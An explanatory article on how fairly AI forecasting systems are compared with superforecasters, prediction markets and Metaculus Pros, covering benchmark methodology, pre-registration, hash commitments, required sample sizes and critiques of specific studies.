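The superforecasters' index later fell from 80.3 to 75.6, although their forecasts had not changed. The benchmark had added harder market questions, which raised the average difficulty by 37% and lowered everyone's index. Comparing an index published in April with one published in August would therefore make it seem that the superforecasters had got worse.

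### Checking the count of 442

The benchmark's methodology supports Dominus's general conclusion that most entries do worse than the market price, but the count of 442 out of 527 needs qualification.

The test used ForecastBench's adjusted scores, which compare entries with the price on the due date. Dominus instead describes the 442 entries as having done worse than the price they were shown, which was about ten days older. An entry that copied the older price exactly would trail by 0.0076 on average and, with enough questions, would count as significantly worse. Fewer than 442 entries would probably have failed if they had been compared with the price they were shown. If the average penalty for the older price applies to the questions Cassi and the superforecasters answered, their leads over that price would grow to about 0.030 and 0.025.

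The due-date price may still be the fairer baseline for systems with web access. The institute noted that a model could beat the supplied price by looking up the current one. On the published tournament leaderboard, 204 of 273 entries scored no higher than copying the supplied price would have, and 239 scored no higher than copying the due-date price would have.

The larger count, 527 entries rather than 273, comes from the benchmark's forecast files. It probably includes runs in which models never saw a price, and it includes models going back to 2024. The result therefore doesn't mean that 84% of current AI forecasters are worse than the market.

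Dominus reports 437 entries significantly below the price before correcting for multiple tests and 442 after, but such a correction can't add significant results. The two counts must come from different tests, perhaps a two-sided one before the correction and a one-sided one after it. The difference of five entries out of 527 has little effect on the conclusion.

Dominus also checked whether the superforecasters had happened to get questions on which the market was easier to beat. Forecasters generally did best against the market when its price was near 50%. Adjusting for the mix of prices raised the superforecasters' lead only from 0.0173 to 0.0179, so their lead doesn't seem to come from getting easier questions.

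### Useful forecasts that lose to the price

Combining a market's prices with the probabilities of a less accurate forecaster can still improve the market's score. Let C be the average across questions of the market's error (its price minus the outcome) multiplied by the forecaster's error (their probability minus the outcome), and let M be the market's Brier score. Moving every price slightly towards the forecaster's probability improves the market's score whenever C is smaller than M. A forecaster who copies the market exactly makes the same errors, so C equals M and the score doesn't change. The system built by Halawi and colleagues was less accurate than the crowd, but mixing in its forecasts slightly improved the crowd's score because its errors were different enough.

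Vaticinus Research's *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026) applied this kind of test to 25 rounds of ForecastBench. It found that leading language models added almost no information beyond the market price, and that larger models did no better. In the one round with published human forecasts, superforecasters added at least ten times as much information as the models. The paper is a company preprint from June 2026. It predates the appearance of Cassi's newest version on the tournament board, so it can't show whether that version adds anything.

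The institute promised a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, which could replace the two-year-old human scores. No results had appeared by early December, and on 19 November Alexander was still citing the July report as evidence of parity. If people and AI systems answered the same questions on the same day, the comparison would no longer depend on difficulty estimates. Good Judgment expects the new round to repeat the old flaws and would prefer a contest with regular updates and questions chosen by people who have decisions to make.

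### Which humans

AI can beat one group of human forecasters while losing to another. ForecastBench also surveyed members of the public in 2024, and their median forecast ranked second, behind the superforecasters. By October 2025 it had dropped to 22nd, below many language models, while the superforecasters were still first.

A group's median forecast is also harder to beat than most of its members' forecasts. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's October 2025 post objected that it compared a single language model with the median of many superforecasters. The average squared error of individual forecasts exceeds the squared error of their average by exactly the variance between them, which is also why a forecaster gains by copying the average of two rivals. If superforecasters' probabilities on a question typically had a standard deviation of ten percentage points, the average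 individual would score 0.01 worse than the group's average forecast, which is half of GPT-4.5's deficit of 0.02 at the time. The median usually behaves much like the average. The objection applies less to Cassi, which combines several models.

Metaculus Cups, the platform's seasonal forecasting tournaments, show how much the size of the human group can matter. In summer 2025, a simple bot run by Metaculus, which combined Gemini 2.5 Pro with a news search service, came 37th of 551 entrants. It also came 37th among the 51 who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions, so it beat all 500 entrants who had answered fewer, but only 14 of its 50 rivals in the smaller group. Entrants collect points question by question, so people who answer only a few are unlikely to rank high, however accurate they are.

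| Metaculus Cup | Bot's place | Among all entrants | Among those who answered most questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | 37th | Top 7% (of 551) | Top 73% (of 51) |
| Autumn 2025 | 23rd | Top 4% (of 539) | Top 55% (of 42) |
| Spring 2026 | 33rd | Top 3% (of 1,130) | Top 61% (of 54) |

(The spring 2026 bot used Claude Sonnet 4.5 instead of Gemini.)

Between autumn and spring, the bot's rank fell from 23rd to 33rd, but its percentile among all entrants improved because the number of entrants doubled. Among the people who answered most questions, it fell from the top 55% to the top 61%. A developer who reported that the bot was in the "top 3%" of all entrants would be presenting a rise in casual sign-ups as better forecasting.

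Specialised systems have done much better than these simple bots. Preseen finished third in the spring 2026 Cup, behind two people, according to *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. In August, partway through the summer Cup, AI systems held five of the top ten places, including first. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, compared such results to exhibition matches and thought they didn't prove that AI was as good as human forecasters. But casual entrants can't inflate a third place as they can a percentile, because adding people who finish below a system doesn't change its rank.

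## Fixing the questions and the analysis in advance

Developers who choose the score, baseline and category after seeing their results can find a flattering comparison in almost any record. With three scores, three baselines and ten sets of questions (the full list and nine categories), they have 90 comparisons to choose from. Pre-registration removes that choice because developers publish a dated statement of the questions, scores and comparisons before anyone knows the results.

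### A sample protocol

A plan has to be exact to be useful. A plan to test the system on "important questions on major platforms" would let developers decide later which questions were important. One way to check a plan is to ask whether two strangers would calculate the same result from it and the raw data. The protocol below is for a hypothetical AI system whose developer wants to compare it with a crowd forecast.

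| Item | Rule |
|---|---|
| Questions | The first 530 yes/no questions to open on one named platform from 1 February 2027 with deadlines within 60 days, taking only the first question about any event |
| Exclusions | Only questions that the platform annuls or marks ambiguous |
| System | One entry, with model version, prompts and code frozen on 31 January |
| Forecast time | 24 hours after each question opens |
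| Missing forecasts | Count as 50% |
| Baseline | The platform's crowd forecast at the same minute |
| Main score | Average difference in Brier score between the crowd and the system |
| Test | Two-sided, at the 5% level |
| Claim of equality | Only if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies within ±0.02 |
| Named category | Questions on which the crowd forecast is between 30% and 70% |
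| Stopping date | One analysis, after the last deadline |
| Publication | Every forecast and the result, whatever it is, within 30 days |

The stopping date matters because repeated checking produces false positives. Suppose two forecasters are equally good, and the developer tests for a difference after each 20% of the questions and stops at the first significant result. The chance of a false positive is then about 14% instead of 5%. Waiting for the last deadline also avoids favouring events that happened early.

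Developers can still explore the data in ways the plan doesn't mention, as long as they label those results as unplanned so that readers know to wait for a test on new questions.

### Proving that nobody changed the forecasts

Forecasting platforms record when each forecast arrives, so readers don't have to trust the forecaster's dates. Developers who want to keep their forecasts secret until the questions settle can publish a hash of the forecast file instead. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns any file into a string of 64 characters. Anyone with the file can calculate the string, but nobody knows a practical way to find a different file that gives the same one. Changing a single forecast from 62% to 63% produces a completely different string.

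The procedure has four steps:

1. The developer puts the questions, the forecasts and a long random string in one file.
2. Before any outcome is known, the developer posts the file's hash on a site that records the date and doesn't allow later edits.
3. After the last question settles, the developer publishes the file.
4. Readers calculate its hash and compare it with the one posted earlier.

The random string stops rivals from guessing the contents. A single forecast in whole percentages has only 101 possible values, so a rival could otherwise hash all 101 versions of the file and see which matched.

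A matching hash proves that the file existed when the developer posted the hash and hasn't changed since, but not that it was the only file. A developer could post 1,024 hashes, one for every possible set of answers to ten yes/no questions, and later publish only the file that turned out to be right. So the plan should state how many files there will be, and readers should treat any unpublished file as a failure. A hash also doesn't show that the AI system produced the forecasts, since someone could have edited them before posting the hash.

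### How many questions a test needs

The number of questions depends on how large a gap the test should detect. It also depends on power, the chance that the test detects a gap of that size if it exists. For a comparison on the same questions, the usual formula is

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × s ÷ d)².

Here d is the true gap in Brier score between the two forecasters, and s is the standard deviation of their score differences on individual questions. The 1.96 comes from the two-sided 5% test and the 0.84 from 80% power. If s is 0.15, as it is for the invented forecaster with nine categories, detecting a gap of 0.02 takes (2.8 × 0.15 ÷ 0.02)², or about 440 questions, and detecting a gap half that size takes four times as many.

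Showing that two forecasters are about equal takes slightly more questions. The developer has to choose a margin, the largest gap that would still count as equal, and show that the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies within that margin. The last column assumes the true gap is zero.

| Brier gap or margin | Questions to detect a gap this large | Questions to show equality within this margin |
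|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 70 | 80 |
| 0.02 | 440 | 480 |
| 0.01 | 1,760 | 1,930 |

The sample protocol requires 530 questions so that about 480 remain if the platform annuls 9% of them, the share Metaculus annulled in its spring 2026 tournament.

The test needs even more questions when some of them are related. If each event has m questions whose score differences have a correlation of r, the test needs 1 + (m − 1)r times as many questions. With five questions per event and a correlation of 0.5, it needs 1,320 questions instead of 440.

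Small tests also exaggerate the gaps they detect. With 31 questions and the same standard deviation, a gap would have to be about 0.055 or more to be significant. A forecaster with a true lead of 0.02 would therefore show either no significant lead or one nearly three times its true size.

### Twelve models against a human crowd

From October 2023 to January 2024, Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues ran a live test that they had registered in advance, reported in *Wisdom of the silicon crowd* (2024). They put 31 yes/no questions from a Metaculus tournament to 12 language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. One question was whether Bitcoin would reach $40,000 before 2024. They asked each model every question three times within 48 hours of the question opening and took the median of all the answers. For comparison, they recorded the median forecast of the tournament's human entrants,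 925 of whom made at least one prediction.

The researchers had registered three comparisons on the Open Science Framework, a public site for research plans. In the first, the AI crowd's average Brier score of 0.20 was significantly better than the 0.25 for always saying 50% (p = 0.026). In the second, the AI crowd did not differ significantly from the human crowd, which scored 0.19 (p = 0.850). In the third, the individual forecasters differed, but mainly because one model, Coral, did very badly.

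The registered plan made the comparison between the two crowds the main analysis. Without it, someone could have made GPT-4's individual score of 0.15 the main result and announced that one model had beaten a crowd of 925 people. The paper labels its unplanned analyses as such.

A test registered in advance can still have too few questions. The published statistics imply a human lead of about 0.008, with a 95% confidence interval from a human lead of 0.090 to an AI lead of 0.074. Applying the first test to the human crowd would give a p-value of about 0.1, so 31 questions were too few to show that even the crowd had beaten a constant forecast of 50%.

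The test made the interval wider than necessary. The reported degrees of freedom show that the test treated the two sets of scores as independent, although both crowds had answered the same questions. If the crowds' scores had a correlation of 0.6, comparing them question by question would have reduced the standard error from 0.041 to 0.027.

#### The unregistered margin

A non-significant difference can't show that two groups are equal, so Schoenegger and colleagues added an equivalence test that they had not preregistered. The two crowds' scores were equivalent within the test's margin of 0.081, or half a standard deviation.

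FutureSearch objected that such a wide margin would treat very different forecasters as equal. Adding the 0.081 margin to the human crowd's score of 0.19 gives 0.271, so a forecaster who always says 50% and scores 0.25 would count as equal to the crowd. Superforecasters and ordinary users of Good Judgment's public site would also count as equal, though their combined forecasts scored 0.146 and 0.195 in the company's own figures. The test had too few questions, only 31, to declare the human crowd equal to a constant 50%, but it probably would have done so with several hundred more questions and the same average scores.

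The objection to the margin is correct. The margin should depend on how large a gap matters to people who use the forecasts, but one based on the spread of the scores also widens when the scores are noisier. However, FutureSearch went too far in saying that the study didn't support the abstract's claim of no statistical difference. The registered test does support that claim, though many readers would take it to mean that the two crowds were equally good.

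The paper's revisions are the closest thing to a reply. In a July 2024 preprint, Schoenegger and colleagues thanked two people for finding a coding error in the equivalence test; both later co-wrote the FutureSearch critique. The preprint's abstract called the two crowds equivalent within "medium-effect-size equivalence bounds". In the version published that November, Schoenegger and colleagues dropped this sentence from the abstract and warned more clearly that the margin was wide and that the study could not show a narrow gap. They kept the margin and the title's claim that the AI crowd's accuracy rivalled the human crowd's.

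The publicity was less cautious. *Can AI Predict the Future*, an article in the business school's magazine, Knowledge at Wharton, quotes co-author Philip Tetlock as saying that AI predictions "aren't just matching human expertise", although the registered comparison could not show that they matched it.

The study also shows how hard it is to keep a live test to its plan. Google changed the model behind its Bard chatbot in December 2023, so the researchers stopped collecting Bard's forecasts. Other forecasts were missing because of technical faults or because a model refused to answer. The researchers collected 1,007 of a possible 1,116 forecasts (90%) and disclosed the gaps and the changes to the models.

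### A backtest and a live test of one system

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) tests a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater. Ten AI agents research each question separately, a supervising agent looks up facts they disagree on, and Platt scaling makes the resulting probability more extreme.

| Test | Forecasts | System | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backtest on ForecastBench | 498 | 0.1076 | Superforecasters, 0.1110 |
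| Backtest on actively traded markets | 1,610 | 0.1258 | Market price, 0.1106 |
| Live test on actively traded markets | 64 | 0.1002 | Market price, 0.1111 |

The abstract describes the system's ForecastBench result as equal to that of superforecasters. The system led by 0.0034, with a p-value of 0.15, apparently from a one-sided test. This implies that the score differences had a standard deviation of about 0.07, half the 0.15 assumed above, so the test was more precise than its sample size suggests. The 95% confidence interval for the lead runs from about −0.003 to 0.010. If the questions are independent and no answers leaked, this backtest is much better evidence of rough equality than the silicon crowd study.

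Alur and colleagues tried several ways of adjusting the probabilities on the same 498 questions, which weakens the evidence that their system was ahead of the superforecasters. Of the nine versions they report, including one with no adjustment, five scored better than the superforecasters and four scored worse. They took their scaling factor from an earlier paper instead of fitting it to these questions, which limits the bias, but they still chose the type of adjustment partly because it did well on these questions. They also adjusted the superforecasters' forecasts in the same way, as FutureSearch had recommended for such comparisons, and their system stayed ahead.

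For the live test, Alur and colleagues sampled 250 open markets each night from 15 to 21 August 2025 and scored the 64 that had closed by 26 August. The system led the market price by 0.0109, but the standard deviation was 0.15, so detecting a true lead of that size would take about 1,500 questions. They acknowledge that 64 markets were too few to distinguish the system's accuracy from the market's. Scoring only markets that closed within days may also have favoured events that happened early, which a rule about deadlines would have prevented.

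The backtest on actively traded markets is the better evidence on whether the system can beat the market. The system trailed the market price by 0.0152, even though leaks would normally help it. The backtest is limited because its 1,610 forecasts come from only 322 markets, each forecast on five dates. The live result does not contradict the backtest, since the two gaps are only about 1.2 standard errors apart.

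### Pros against bots, season by season

Metaculus has run a longer series of live contests between its Pros and AI bots. On a yes/no question, the score is 100 × ln(b/p), where b and p are the probabilities that the bot team and the Pro team gave to the actual outcome. If the Pros gave the outcome 60%, a score of −20 means the bots gave it 49%, and −1.25 means they gave it 59.3%.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
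|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | −6.6 to 6.1 |

(The summer interval is calculated from the p-value of 0.935 that Wilson reports.)

Through mid-2025 the bots showed no clear improvement relative to the Pros, and in the April–June season Metaculus reported a one-sided p-value of 0.00001 for the Pros' lead. By spring 2026 the gap had nearly closed.

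#### Choosing the ten bots

Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* explains that Metaculus ranked the bots on questions that the Pros did not answer and made the top ten into a team. Choosing the ten that did best on the questions the Pros answered could have made the bots look better. The team's forecast on a yes/no question was the median of its members' forecasts. Metaculus then compared the bot team with the Pro team on 99 other questions, drawn at random from each week's list. It hid the Pros' forecasts so that the bots couldn't copy them.

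Only six of the ten bots chosen for the spring team ranked among the ten best on the 99 shared questions. Choosing the team by rank on those questions would have replaced the other four with bots that did better, some of them probably by luck.

The result also depended on the size of the team. In summer 2026, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the Pros, compared with −0.26 for the top ten. Someone who chose the team size after seeing the scores could report either a clear defeat or a near tie. Metaculus set out its general method at the start of the series, but in early 2025 it simplified how it selected bots, so the first two seasons are not perfectly comparable with the rest.

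The choice of score could also have changed the spring conclusion. The Pros did better on 64% of the 99 questions, but the bots won many of theirs by larger margins, so the average scores were almost level. A test that counted only wins would have given a p-value of about 0.01 in the Pros' favour. Counting wins ignores how much better each forecast was, so the average is the more sensible main score, but a developer or critic could have argued for either after seeing the results.

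#### Why p = 0.935 does not prove a tie

The summer data are compatible with the bots giving actual outcomes anywhere from about 6% less probability than the Pros to about 6% more. The p-value of 0.935 therefore isn't strong evidence that the two teams are equal, just as Cassi's p-value of 0.41 on ForecastBench isn't strong evidence of equality. It also doesn't mean there is a 93.5% chance that the teams are equal.

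The summer score is closer to zero than the spring score, but it is weaker evidence of equality because its interval is wider. If people had agreed beforehand to call the teams equal when the 90% interval lay within five points of zero, the spring result would have met that standard and the summer result would not have. Metaculus warned that the spring result "should not be confused with a tie".

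The published p-values also make the change between the two seasons look larger than it was. The spring p-value (0.247) is one-sided, while the summer one (0.935) is two-sided. A two-sided spring test would have given about 0.49. Wilson reports that the change in score was not significant (p = 0.784).

Combining the two seasons gives an average of about −1.0, with an interval from −4.1 to 2.1. That interval rules out a gap like those of early 2025, but not a small lead for either team. Individual Pros also did better than the team scores might suggest. In summer, four of the ten beat every individual bot.

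### What registration leaves open

Developers who register their questions in advance can still choose easy ones. The invented forecaster, whose list of 100 questions included 80 strong favourites, could fix every detail beforehand, answer every question on time and report a hit rate of 87% without any skill. Readers therefore need to check the baseline in a plan as closely as the baseline in a finished result.

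Developers can also file many plans and publish only one. If 20 systems are no better than the crowd and each has its own registered test, at least one will probably show a significant lead by luck, just as one of 20 categories would. A public registry helps if it lists every plan a developer has filed, including abandoned ones. But a developer could still run the tests privately first and register only the system that did best, which would defeat the registry unless the registered test used new questions.

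Live tests are slow, and this is the hardest limit to avoid. Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament opened 327 questions in 14 weeks, about 180 of them yes/no. At that rate, the sample protocol would need about nine months to collect its 530 yes/no questions, and up to two more months for the last ones to settle. A prediction market could supply questions faster, but many would have nearly certain answers or concern the same events.

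Small gaps take even longer to detect. The spring scores varied by about 18 points from question to question, so detecting a true gap of 1.25 points would take roughly 1,660 shared questions. At about 100 questions per season and three seasons a year, collecting them would take more than five years, and the original bots would be out of use by then.

Results also take time to appear. The spring questions settled by May, but Wilson's *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (2026) came out on 2 September, when developers might already have replaced the systems it described.

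A plan can allow for updates to a forecaster by registering a rule instead of a fixed version, such as using whatever version the developer offers to the public on the day each question opens. Metaculus similarly lets outside developers update their bots during a season, but keeps its own bots unchanged. A good result for an updated bot is evidence that its developer can maintain a good forecaster, but it can't be credited to any one version. Developers who want to make a claim about a single version can use backtests to choose it, then run the registered live test only on that version.
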